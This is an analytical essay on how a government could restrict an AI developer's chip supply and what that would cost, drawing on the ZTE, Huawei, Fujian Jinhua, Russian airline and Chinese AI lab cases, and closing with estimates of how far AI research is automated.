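ZTE's revenue for 2018 fell by 21.4%, according to *Despite a $1 billion loss ZTE is seeing light*, an article on the news site Telecoms.com. The ban covered 24% of the year, so the fall is about what we would expect if ZTE had sold almost nothing during the ban and then returned to normal. ZTE's net loss of $1.04 billion was only slightly larger than the fine, and the company was profitable again by the third quarter.

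Huawei, ZTE's larger Chinese rival, was similarly dependent on foreign chips but had far longer to prepare. On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, which identifies foreign organisations that suppliers need a licence to export to, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020). TSMC could still make processors designed by HiSilicon, Huawei's chip division, but the department restricted this in May 2020. On 17 August 2020 the department extended the restriction to foreign chips made with American technology whenever Huawei had any part in the transaction, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

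Huawei had used the time to stockpile chips. Its revenue still grew by 3.8% in 2020 but fell by 11% in the last quarter, according to Fortune (2021). The drop came about a year and a half after the first listing, but less than five months after the August rule. An analyst quoted in the same article expected the stockpile to run out in the first half of 2021.

The damage was plain by the end of that year. Huawei's revenue fell by 28.5% to 636.8 billion yuan, according to Capacity Media's *Huawei revenue falls 28.5% in a year as US sanctions continue*. Part of the fall came from the sale of Honor, Huawei's budget phone brand (Taipei Times, 2022). But Huawei had sold Honor when chips were running short, so the sale was itself partly an effect of the cut-off. The clearest measure is HiSilicon's revenue, which Gartner estimated had fallen by 81%, from $8.2 billion to $1.5 billion, according to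 the South China Morning Post.

Huawei's business with telecoms carriers stayed stable. A company sells far fewer base stations than phones, so a stockpile of chips for base stations probably lasts much longer.

Huawei recovered, but slowly. In August 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a processor that HiSilicon had designed and the Chinese company SMIC had manufactured. MITRE's *Battle Damage Assessment of U.S. Actions Toward Huawei (2019-2020)* (2022) had found no increase in Huawei's chip patents after the sanctions and concluded that the company did not seem to be developing its own chip technology, but patents turned out to be a poor guide. Huawei reported revenue of about 862 billion yuan for 2024, 3% less than in 2020. By then it also sold much more software and equipment for cars, so its phone business may not have recovered to the same extent.

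### A plant that lost its suppliers' engineers

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese company, had built a $6 billion plant to make memory chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) put the company on the Entity List from 30 October 2018. The department argued that the plant probably used American technology and that its output would threaten the long-term survival of American suppliers.

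Engineers from the equipment makers were working inside the plant at the time. Those from Applied Materials, an American company, left on the day of the announcement, according to Caixin's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018), which carries a Bloomberg report. Two other American companies recalled their engineers. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto wafers, pulled out within days and left a second production line unfinished. UMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker that was helping Jinhua develop its memory, suspended the work on 31 October.

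Jinhua had a pilot line that produced 5,000 usable wafers a month, and it planned to reach 60,000. It lost the prospect of that expansion within days, but the pilot line could keep running. A few months later, Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* relayed a Financial Times report that production would stop by March 2019, about five months after the listing, as imported materials ran out. By then more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent were back in Taiwan.

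An American court cleared Jinhua of economic espionage in February 2024, as Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Cleared in U.S. Criminal Trade Secrets Case* (2024) reports. The company had survived, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory makers are dumping DDR4 memory on the market* describes it expanding production and selling its chips for half the price of South Korean ones. DDR4 is an older type of memory that the leading manufacturers are leaving behind. Seven years after the listing, TechInsights' *JHICC CA4S8G16V 25nm 8Gb DDR4 DRAM Array Process Analysis* (2025) examined one of Jinhua's chips and identified its design as the first generation of its family.

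Jinhua's experience is relevant to hardware that an AI developer has received but not yet installed. The earlier calculations included such hardware as extra compute, which is correct only if someone can get the racks working. If the chipmaker's engineers leave on the first day of a cut-off, the developer's own staff have to do it. They should find this easier than Jinhua found installing chipmaking tools, because the racks arrive assembled and tested and the developer has usually installed many like them. But with a new design, such as the GB200 racks that overheated in early 2025, losing the engineers could delay installation by months.

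### Four years without official aircraft parts

At the end of February 2022, Russian airlines and other operators were using 1,290 civilian aircraft, according to the Carnegie Endowment. About 70% were foreign-made, and those carried 95% of the country's air traffic. After the invasion of Ukraine, Western governments banned the supply of aircraft and spare parts to Russia. Airbus and Boeing stopped doing business there, and many certified workshops abroad stopped working on Russian jets.

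In March 2023, Russia's airlines were still flying 467 Airbus and Boeing jets, compared with 544 a year earlier, according to figures from the data company Cirium in Philip (2023), *Russian airlines continue operating Western-made fleet by moving components from old aircrafts*. Many observers had expected a rapid collapse, and Bayer (2022), in *Sanctions*, wrote in November 2022 that the collapse of the country's airlines "seems imminent".

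Even that 14% fall may have had little to do with missing parts. It amounts to 77 jets, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that foreign owners impounded the same number of their leased jets. The match may be a coincidence, since the two sources may not count the same types of aircraft, but impounding could account for most or all of the first year's decline.

Airlines kept the rest in service partly by stripping other aircraft for parts. They had reportedly begun doing this by July 2022, and the Russian regulator allowed it at the end of that year, according to Oliver Wyman's *Ukraine Sanctions Stifle Russia’s Commercial Aviation*. Airlines also smuggled parts through third countries. Oliver Wyman forecast that by 2033 the fleet would be 25% smaller than before the war.

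More signs of strain appeared in the third year. Russian aircraft had 11 engine failures between 1 December 2024 and 20 January 2025, more than twice as many as in the previous two months, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia’s airlines face growing crisis as sanctions strangle aircraft maintenance*. The numbers are small, and the source is a Ukrainian newspaper. Passenger traffic fell in 2025 because the fleet was shrinking, according to a report in the Russian newspaper Izvestia summarised in Russian Life's *Turbulence (and Cannibalization) for Russian Airlines* (2026). RFE/RL's *Russia Dusts Off Ukrainian-Designed, Soviet-Era Passenger Jets As Sanctions Bite* reports that airlines also planned to return 12 mothballed aircraft to service in 2026, including a model that Russia had grounded over safety concerns.

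By late June 2026 about 19% of the airlines' aircraft were grounded, according to AeroTime's *Russian airlines weakened by sanctions operate with 19% of fleets grounded*. If all of them had been flying when the sanctions began, and the airlines had lost the same proportion of their working fleet each year, that proportion would be

1 − 0.81^(1/4.33) = 4.8% a year,

where 4.33 is the number of years since the sanctions. At that rate, half the fleet would still be flying after 14 years. The estimate is rough. It counts aircraft in routine maintenance, which every airline has, and it leaves out any that Russian airlines have scrapped.

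The share of aircraft out of service also varied widely between airlines. S7, the country's largest private airline, had about a third of its fleet out of service, including 32 Airbus A320neo-family jets with engine problems and parts shortages. The charter airline Azur Air was flying only six of its 23 aircraft after the regulator ordered engine inspections, according to Jetsetter Guide's *Sanctions Ground Fifth of Russian Aviation Fleet*. Sanctions do not explain all of this, since airlines in other countries have also grounded A320neos because of defects in one type of engine, but those airlines, unlike Russian ones, can send the engines back to the manufacturer.

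An AI developer with many accelerators of the same type runs a similar risk. Even if only a few per cent fail each year, they can have an undetected defect that later disables a large part of the stock at once, which is when the developer would most need the vendor.

### Chinese AI developers after four years of chip controls

US restrictions on chip sales to China are the closest case in subject matter, but also the hardest to interpret. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China, and it has tightened and loosened the rules several times since. Chinese developers kept the chips they already had and could buy weaker versions that Nvidia made to comply with the rules. One of these was the H800, which the United States also banned in October 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report.

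Some developers have said that they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its report on the later V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because the company had used less compute to train it. A shortage may also affect customers. Caixin has reported that a surge in demand for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 made the company pause sign-ups, but such a surge can overwhelm even a developer with enough chips.

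These statements are evidence that a shortage exists, but they are weak evidence of its size. A developer has reason to blame its weaknesses on a lack of chips, and to make a good result look more impressive by saying how few chips it had.

Substitutes for accelerators are also harder to make than a phone processor. They require high-bandwidth memory as well as a factory like SMIC's, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron control 97% of production of that memory, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. The leading Chinese memory maker, CXMT, was still producing the second generation of it, while Nvidia's GB300 uses the fifth.

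Two recent estimates suggest that Chinese models nevertheless trail by only months. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind the leading models. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks.

Neither figure isolates the effect of chips. Epoch AI compared open models with the best models of any kind. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, but the open group also includes American models, and a Chinese developer may keep a better model to itself. The institute's result covers only two models and one kind of work, and those models may be stronger or weaker at other work.

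Measuring the effect of the controls also requires knowing how far behind Chinese developers would have been without them. The period before the controls offers little basis for comparison, because they came less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The developers also never lost all access to chips. They have rented chips abroad, bought smuggled ones and had broken ones repaired in local workshops. Since 2025, their own government has held back some chips that Washington would have let them have.

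A lag in months is also a poor measure of a gap in compute. Suppose that models improved only through compute and that the leading developers tripled theirs every year. A developer four months behind would then have 3^(−4/12), or 69%, of the leaders' compute, and one seven months behind would have 53%. Chinese developers probably don't have that much after four years of controls on Nvidia's best chips. Other factors are probably shortening their lag, such as more efficient algorithms or training on the answers of American models, which American developers have accused them of doing. A blocked developer in another country could use some of these methods too.

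### Why some firms stop in weeks and others decline over years

| Case | Date of the order | What suppliers had to withhold | Stock held | First visible damage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE | April 2018 | American parts, software and servicing | Chips for one to two months | Main operations stopped within 24 days | US lifted the ban after 89 days, in return for a fine, monitors and a new board |
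| Fujian Jinhua | October 2018 | Equipment, parts and engineers | Imported materials for about five months | Expansion stopped within days | Company later made an older type of memory |
| Huawei | May 2019; tightened in 2020 | American parts, then foreign chips made with American technology | Chips until about the first half of 2021 | Revenue fell 11% in the last quarter of 2020 | Revenue fell 28.5% in 2021 and had nearly recovered by 2024 |
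| Russian airlines | Early 2022 | Aircraft, parts, software and maintenance | Several hundred Western jets, some of which could supply parts | Airlines reportedly began stripping aircraft by July 2022 | About 19% of aircraft grounded by June 2026 |
| Chinese AI developers | October 2022; changed several times | Nvidia's best chips | Chips bought earlier; quantity unknown | Developers complained of a shortage by 2024 | Still releasing models that trail by months |

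A firm that needs imported parts can keep going for roughly

months of supply = parts in stock ÷ parts used each month.

ZTE put a new processor into every phone it sold, so its supply lasted a month or two. Huawei used parts in the same way but held many more of them. Once a manufacturer like these runs out of an essential part, it can't make the product at all. An airline needs a new part only when an old one wears out, so it can carry thousands more passengers on the aircraft it already has. If it runs out of a part, it has to ground the aircraft that need one but can keep flying the others.

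Day to day, an AI developer operates much more like the airline, because it can serve another million customers or train another model on the chips it already has. In the earlier model, a developer that lost 9% of its chips a year and kept a 5% spare pool could hold its clusters at full size for about six months. Jinhua's materials were expected to last for a similar time. After that, the developer would lose less than 1% of its chips a month, while Jinhua faced a complete stop.

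The developer's plans to grow are more like Jinhua's second production line, which stopped within days. If the order also barred the developer from using its existing chips, or told its cloud company to end their contract, the effect would be closer to that of ZTE's cut-off.

The comparison with airlines understates the developer's risk, because an AI developer's customers can switch to a competitor with a better model in minutes. Russian airlines have the domestic market largely to themselves, so their domestic passengers can't switch to a foreign airline with newer jets. Some of the developer's customers might leave as soon as they heard about the cut-off, as ZTE's did, because they would expect its next model to be late. An airline can fly 81% of its aircraft and still provide much the same service as before, but a developer with 81% of its original compute would be far behind competitors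 that had tripled theirs every year.

In another respect, a developer's machines may stay in use longer than aircraft. An airline has to ground a jet when an engine might fail, because people could die, but a developer can run a GPU until it breaks and then restart the job. However, a few missing parts can idle many working chips in a large training job, while grounding one jet doesn't stop the others from flying.

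The foreign firms also had governments that wanted them to survive. Chinese state investors paid for Jinhua's plant. Trump reconsidered the ban on ZTE as a favour to China's president, Xi Jinping, according to TechCentral. Russia re-registered the leased jets so that airlines could keep them, and its regulator let them strip aircraft for parts. A state that wanted to restrain its own developer would give it no such help, so the developer probably couldn't keep its machines running for as long as Russia's airlines have kept flying.

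## How could a developer keep computing, and what would stopping it cost the state?

Without its government's help, a blocked developer would have to rely on its cash, suppliers and customers, but it could use them in several ways to keep computing. The state would have to spend money and lose goodwill to stop it.

### Buying ahead

Spare parts are the cheapest thing to stockpile. If 9% of chips fail permanently each year, a firm with a million H100s would need about 188,000 replacements over two years. These would cost $7.5 billion at $40,000 each, which is Zeoli's figure for a 2023 H100 with its share of the server and network. The firm would then have all its compute after two years instead of 83%. But if its rivals tripled their compute every year, the firm's compute relative to theirs would fall to 11% of its starting level, instead of 9% without the spares.

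Keeping pace with those rivals would take a much larger reserve. To cover T years, a firm with a running stock of S0 needs

reserve = S0 × (3^T − 1).

| Length of cut-off | Reserve, as a multiple of running stock | Cost for a firm with a million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.7 | $29 billion |
| 12 months | 2.0 | $80 billion |
| 18 months | 4.2 | $168 billion |
| 24 months | 8.0 | $320 billion |

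The costs are rough. Newer chips do more computing per dollar than the H100, but orders this large would push prices up.

Anthropic could afford part of such a reserve. On 30 June 2026 it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to thezvi's blog commentary on its share prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Together these would buy 3.3 million H100s at the same price. But even two million would draw about 1.4 gigawatts, not counting cooling and networks, so the firm would also need buildings and power for them.

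Chips in storage also become obsolete. Zeoli estimates that an H100 earns about $50,000 in its first two years, half of its six-year total. An owner who stored one for those two years would forgo more than its purchase price.

Installing the chips at once makes more sense, which means growing faster than planned. Anthropic would find that hard because customer demand already exceeds its compute, Tom's Hardware reports. TSMC's advanced packaging lines have orders into 2027, according to 赵's article *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Huawei had about a year to build its stockpile before Washington restricted its processors, and a developer might get much less time.

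A state could watch customs records for unusual purchases and act early, though a firm that rents its chips would barely appear in those records. Once the hardware is in the country, a US president would find it hard to take away without a requisition power.

### Several chip makers, one set of factories

Anthropic uses accelerators from four chip designers. Its prospectus, filed in October 2026, lists deals that Tom's Hardware adds up to between $782 billion and $807 billion:

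| Hardware | Suppliers | Stated value ($ billion) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPUs | Broadcom, Google and other providers | 401–426 | 51–53% |
| Nvidia GPUs | SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Nscale, Lambda | 251 | 31–32% |
| Amazon's cloud, including Trainium | Amazon | 110 | 14% |
| AMD GPUs | AMD | 20 | 3% |

The values mix minimums, maximums and estimates, so the shares are approximate.

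Having several suppliers protects a developer if one refuses to sell. Suppose a firm planned to triple its compute in a year, with a third of the new capacity coming from Nvidia, and only Nvidia stopped deliveries. The firm would finish the year with 2.33 times its original compute, or 78% of what it had planned. Other suppliers could not fill the gap quickly. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) announced a deal for several gigawatts of TPU capacity, which it expected to start coming online in 2027.

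This variety still leaves Anthropic dependent on shared factories, although Converge Digest, a trade publication, claims it has "decoupled" the company's work from any single bottleneck in the supply chain. 赵 names Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon's cloud division as customers that keep TSMC's advanced packaging lines full, and three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need.

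Anthropic tells investors that its dependence on TSMC in Taiwan is a significant weakness, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also says efforts to make advanced chips elsewhere are at an early stage, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. A developer that spent years designing its own accelerator would probably then join the same queue at TSMC to have it made.

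Using several makes of accelerator protects a developer most against informal pressure. Washington would have to persuade Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Broadcom instead of one company, and any of them could refuse or make the request public. Using several makes protects the developer much less against an import ban that covers them all.

### Chips made in the United States

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, has said that about 30% of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips will be in Arizona "after completion", according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. This figure is not the share of American accelerators that would come from Arizona, and it does not cover Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which use an older process.

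TSMC has not said when it will finish its Arizona expansion. In July 2026 it raised its planned investment there by $100 billion to $265 billion, but said the pace would depend on demand, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs*. The first Arizona factory already makes 4-nanometre chips at a profit. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the second was to receive its equipment in late 2026 and the third in September 2027. Volume production at the second should start in the second half of 2027, according to the Arizona Technology Council.

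Packaging will take longer. TSMC aims to offer advanced packaging in Arizona before 2029, and the packaging company Amkor plans to open a plant there in early 2028. In April 2026 much of Arizona's output was still going to Taiwan for packaging, according to 정's *TSMC “美애리조나에 패키징 공장…2029년 이전 구축*, a Korean newspaper article based on a Reuters interview. Those chips have to cross the US border again before an American developer can use them, so customs officers can stop them there.

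The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, expects the United States to keep depending on Taiwan for advanced chips, South Korea for memory, and Taiwan and Mexico for server assembly through 2030. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) also puts production costs 50% higher in Arizona than in Taiwan. CCIA opposes chip tariffs, so it has reason to stress the dependence, but TSMC's own dates for packaging support its view.

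American factories would be little help to a developer cut off before about 2028. After that, they could make border controls less effective, but they would also bring more of the supply chain under direct American jurisdiction. Washington would then need power over domestic sales, such as an allocation order, rather than over imports.

### Data centres in other countries

Machines abroad could help a blocked developer more than any stockpile. Suppose a fifth of its compute is overseas and it can keep tripling that share every year, while the rest shrinks by 9% a year. If its rivals triple all their compute each year, the developer's compute relative to theirs falls to 44% of its starting level after 12 months, compared with 30% if it had no overseas capacity. After 24 months it is 27% instead of 9%. The advantage would be greater if suppliers sent the blocked deliveries abroad.

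A cloud company with spare machines overseas could provide them within days, but a new site usually takes a year or more to build. Park, writing on the news site Forkast, says Anthropic's computing deals span three continents. It is unclear how much of that capacity is outside the United States.

The host state's customs officers cannot stop a delivery to a data centre in Norway, but the state still has power over the developer. To run a model abroad, the developer has to send a copy there, and Washington could require an export licence for that. It restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June 2026 and lifted the restrictions late that month, as Newsbeast and Fortune (2026) report. The order barred foreign nationals from the company's top models, and Anthropic could comply in time only by switching them off for everyone, according to a software executive quoted in ITPro's *What enterprises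 can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*.

A similar restriction could keep a developer's best existing models out of foreign data centres. It would be less effective against a new model trained abroad from the start, unless the rules also covered the developer's code and research.

The country hosting the machines might help the American government, or it might see a chance to attract a leading developer. In the second case, the United States could lose the data centres, the jobs and eventually its influence over the firm.

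### Used chips

A developer could probably replace broken chips on the second-hand market, but not grow much. A firm with a million H100s that loses 9% a year needs about 94,000 replacements annually. At $18,500 each, the price of a used H100 in March 2026, they would cost $1.7 billion. To triple its stock, the firm would need two million used chips, a tenth of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Those would cost $37 billion before the firm's own buying raised the price.

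Owners had little reason to sell on that scale while rents were rising. Scarcity raises resale prices too, as the tripling of H200 server prices in China suggests. The state could also require a permit for large domestic sales. It would have few sellers to watch, because five companies own most of the world's AI compute.

### Taking compute away from customers

A developer can move chips from customers to research within days, and the state could hardly prevent it without inspectors inside the firm. The developer pays for this mainly in lost revenue. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic used $2.38 billion of compute to serve paying customers and earned $16.29 billion from them, so each dollar of that compute brought in

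16.29 ÷ 2.38 = $6.84 of revenue.

Anthropic would lose much less by taking compute from free users first. Serving them used at most $640 million of compute, equal to about 11% of the $5.93 billion or more that went to training, research and internal use. Moving a quarter of the compute that served paying customers would add another 10%, but the company would lose about $4.1 billion in revenue over six months. It could reduce that loss by dropping its least profitable services first.

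Its cash reserves would let it absorb such losses for a while. But Tom's Hardware estimates that the developer's five largest supply deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers had delivered everything. Without revenue, $131.7 billion would cover about 15 months of those payments, with nothing left for other expenses. A cut-off would reduce some bills, because Nscale, for example, charges only for capacity it has delivered, but Google and Amazon can demand minimum payments regardless of use.

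Customers would complain to the government as well as to the developer. In a Zapier survey of 500 American executives, reported by ITPro, 47% said their business would stop working properly if their main AI vendor shut off its service the next day. Zapier sells automation software, and executives may overestimate their dependence, but the state would face political pressure even if the true share were much lower.

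### What a measure against everyone would cost

Broad restrictions on AI hardware are legally simpler than restrictions on one developer, but they affect every buyer. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (October 2026) estimates that a 25% tariff on the chips and servers in US data centres would cost the country about $180 billion a year in investment and output, or 0.56% of GDP, and endanger 474,000 jobs.

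The estimate updates a model from June. CCIA assumed that computing equipment makes up 78% of data-centre spending, that 80% of the equipment is imported, and that suppliers pass on the whole tariff:

78% × 80% × 25% = 15.6%.

A tariff would thus act like a 15.6% tax on building data centres. CCIA then judged how much of their planned spending different builders would cancel, delay beyond the period studied or move abroad:

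| Builder | Share of planned spending | Share of its spending lost | Contribution to total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies using their own money | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Specialist developers and AI cloud companies, mostly using debt | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Other businesses | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| All builders | 100% | | 20% |

Finally, it counted each dollar of lost investment as a dollar of lost GDP. The June version put the loss at $450 billion over five years. The October version covers 2027 to 2031 and assumes much larger building plans, which raises the loss to $900 billion.

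The Next Web points out that CCIA's members would have to pay the tariff, and considers the 80% import share the most important assumption. The cancellation rates look at least as uncertain. If the companies that borrow canceled 20% of their plans instead of 40%, the total loss would fall from 20% to 14%, and the yearly cost from $180 billion to about $126 billion. The model also counts a project that moves to Canada as a complete loss, and leaves out any money that investors would put into something else in the United States.

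ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* finds that a 25% tariff on chips would cost a cumulative $1.6 trillion in GDP over ten years. CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* estimates that a 100% tariff on chips and products containing them would add $1.4 trillion to the cost of building data centres. A ban would do more damage than a tariff, because companies could not pay to get round it.

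A state would also get little for this money if it wanted to weaken only one developer. The target's domestic rivals would pay the same tariff, so its standing among them would barely change. A developer with more than $100 billion in hand might even gain on competitors that have to borrow. A broad measure makes more sense if the state wants to slow all its developers.

### What a measure against one firm would cost

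Restricting one firm would do far less damage to the economy, but the government would need help from companies that profit from that firm. ITPro reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud providers between January and September 2026. Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic shares by $50.5 billion in the second quarter, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If Amazon helped cut Anthropic off, it would reduce the value of that investment and lose a customer that has promised it at least $110 billion.

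After Hegseth's order, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all assured customers that they would keep offering Claude outside defence work, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's lawyers studied the rule and concluded that the company could continue working with Anthropic on non-defence projects. If a government's order leaves any room for interpretation, it should expect its suppliers to keep working with the developer in the same way.

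Nvidia might find it easier to obey, since it could sell the withheld chips to another customer during a shortage. But it supplies developers largely through cloud companies. Four or five customers have provided about half its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI, and the largest of them also serve developers. Nvidia would have to ask these companies to limit how they use hardware they have already bought.

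SpaceXAI is the supplier most able to cut Anthropic off without a government order. It competes with Anthropic, and after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can end their deal with 90 days' notice. The research firm PitchBook estimates that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. SpaceXAI would give up about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery unless it found another tenant or used the machines itself.

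### The government's own dependence

The state may be using the models of the company it wants to weaken. The Defense Department had until late August 2026 to stop using Claude. By mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to Fortune. In late August Emil Michael said the removal was more than 90% complete and was proceeding gradually because Claude was part of complex systems, according to *Угроза нацбезопасности США почти устранена* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was close to finishing the move for classified work.

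MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the Defense Department announced that it had stopped only after the D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September, about a month or more after the deadline. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*. Claude helped analysts identify possible targets as part of Maven, the department's main platform for sorting intelligence.

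The department needed at least seven months to replace one supplier, even with Google, OpenAI and others as alternatives. A developer cut off from chips would lose about half its relative standing in the same time. The government could keep using the models it already had, but might have to wait longer for improved ones. A country with only one leading developer, such as France with Mistral, would probably have to buy a replacement from abroad.

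### Investors and foreign rivals

Anthropic's investors have tolerated a lot of political risk. The company warns them about selective enforcement and unfavourable treatment in government purchasing, according to Newsbeast. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also lists nationalisation among the company's political risks. Yet in May 2026, three months after Hegseth's order, investors put $65 billion into the company at a valuation of about $965 billion, according to Converge Digest. By October it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

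Losing access to chips would probably alarm investors more than losing defence contracts did, because AI developers' valuations depend on growth. The damage could spread to companies that borrow to build data centres for the developer. Lambda expects about $41.3 billion from Anthropic, and Nscale expects up to $44.6 billion. Their lenders could lose money if the government blocked chip deliveries, and might charge other data-centre builders more for loans in case it happened again.

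Foreign developers would gain less if Washington cut off chips to one American developer than if it cut off all of them. If it restricted only Anthropic, most of Anthropic's customers could move to OpenAI or Google, and other American companies could buy the chips Anthropic had ordered. If it restricted every American developer, Chinese companies could catch up. They trailed by roughly four to seven months in 2026 and might close the gap in about that time if American progress stopped completely, but it would not, because American developers would keep their existing machines. China also has a draft plan for $295 billion of data centres without Nvidia hardware, according to The Next Web.

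### When the state sees an emergency

A government that feared a catastrophe might consider these costs acceptable. If CCIA's figure of 0.56% of GDP a year is correct, and a disaster would cost the country a full year's GDP, the measure would need to reduce the chance of that disaster by more than 0.56 percentage points each year to be worth its cost. Amodei estimates a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, according to Nolan. A government that believed even the lower figure would accept costs far above $180 billion a year for a measure that substantially reduced the risk.

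The calculation depends on how much withholding chips would reduce the risk. An emergency does not make the measure work faster, but it does make it easier to get suppliers to cooperate. A cloud company that protects a profitable customer during a contract dispute may cooperate if officials can show it evidence of serious danger.

### Would a threat be enough?

If the developer gave in to a threat, the state could avoid most of these costs. Suppose L is what the developer expects to lose if the state carries out the threat, p is the chance that the state does so and wins in court, and C is the cost of complying. A developer that considers only money gives in when

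C < p × L.

If a developer would lose $100 billion in a cut-off and sees a 20% chance of one, it should accept any demand that costs it less than $20 billion. Anything that makes a cut-off more damaging to the state lowers the developer's estimate of that chance, because the developer knows about the damage too. Long-term contracts increase the developer's potential loss, because it may have to pay for hardware it can't receive, but they also lower its estimate of the chance of a cut-off by giving its suppliers more reason to resist the state.

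ZTE and Anthropic both held out against a threat but gave way to a measure in force. ZTE broke its promises while an export ban against it was suspended, then accepted nearly everything Washington asked once the ban took effect. Anthropic refused Hegseth's ultimatum in February 2026 but obeyed the export order in June. The demands also differed, however, and in February Anthropic was defending limits it had adopted on principle.

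A threat also gives the developer time to order parts, rent capacity abroad and go to court. The state could make its threat more believable by holding a few shipments and offering to release them. This would do little lasting harm if the developer complied quickly.

Whether a threat to withhold chips would work depends largely on what the state demands. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow its research only if the rest of the industry does too. A threat could therefore secure access for inspectors fairly easily. But Anthropic believes it would lose to its rivals if it did not use its models to improve their successors. If the state told Anthropic alone to slow down, complying would leave it behind its rivals, much as a chip cut-off would, so it would have little reason to give in. The state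 could make complying less damaging by imposing the same limit on those rivals.

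## Would the shortage bite before automated AI research gave the developer an advantage?

A developer that refused to slow down would still have its machines, and AI systems running on them might do more and more of its research. Automated AI research means AI research and engineering done largely by AI systems instead of human staff. If it made progress fast enough, the developer could pull ahead of rivals that had many more chips. The argument that a state can prevent this by withholding chips has four steps:

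1. AI systems speed up AI research.
2. Research can go on getting faster only if the developer adds chips.
3. A state can stop the developer from adding chips.
4. The state can therefore stop the developer from pulling away.

A state that controls both imports and domestic sales can stop most of the supply, apart from chips in other countries and those the developer already has. It is less certain that AI already speeds up research very much, or that a large speed-up would require new chips. Even if both are true, the shortage might take effect too late to stop the developer from gaining an advantage.

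### How much of the research is automated?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

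Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into 542 categories of varying detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then assigned the index's levels, so Anthropic relied on Claude to assess Claude's own work. The index measures who does the work rather than how quickly it gets done, so a task that Claude leads may not finish any sooner than before.

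OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research staff were running AI agents for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than the staff had worked.

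OpenAI's agents still need a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents also did very little high-level planning. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still working under human supervision, by March 2028.

These measurements are hard to compare because Anthropic rated kinds of tasks and OpenAI counted hours and interventions. Neither company measured how much faster its models are improving as a result. OpenAI expects its overall progress to speed up by less than its figures for code and experiments. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its own pace.

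### How much faster does it make the staff?

Anthropic's employees reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say this figure is very likely too high. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, estimates with low confidence that the gain was equivalent to everyone working about 55% faster.

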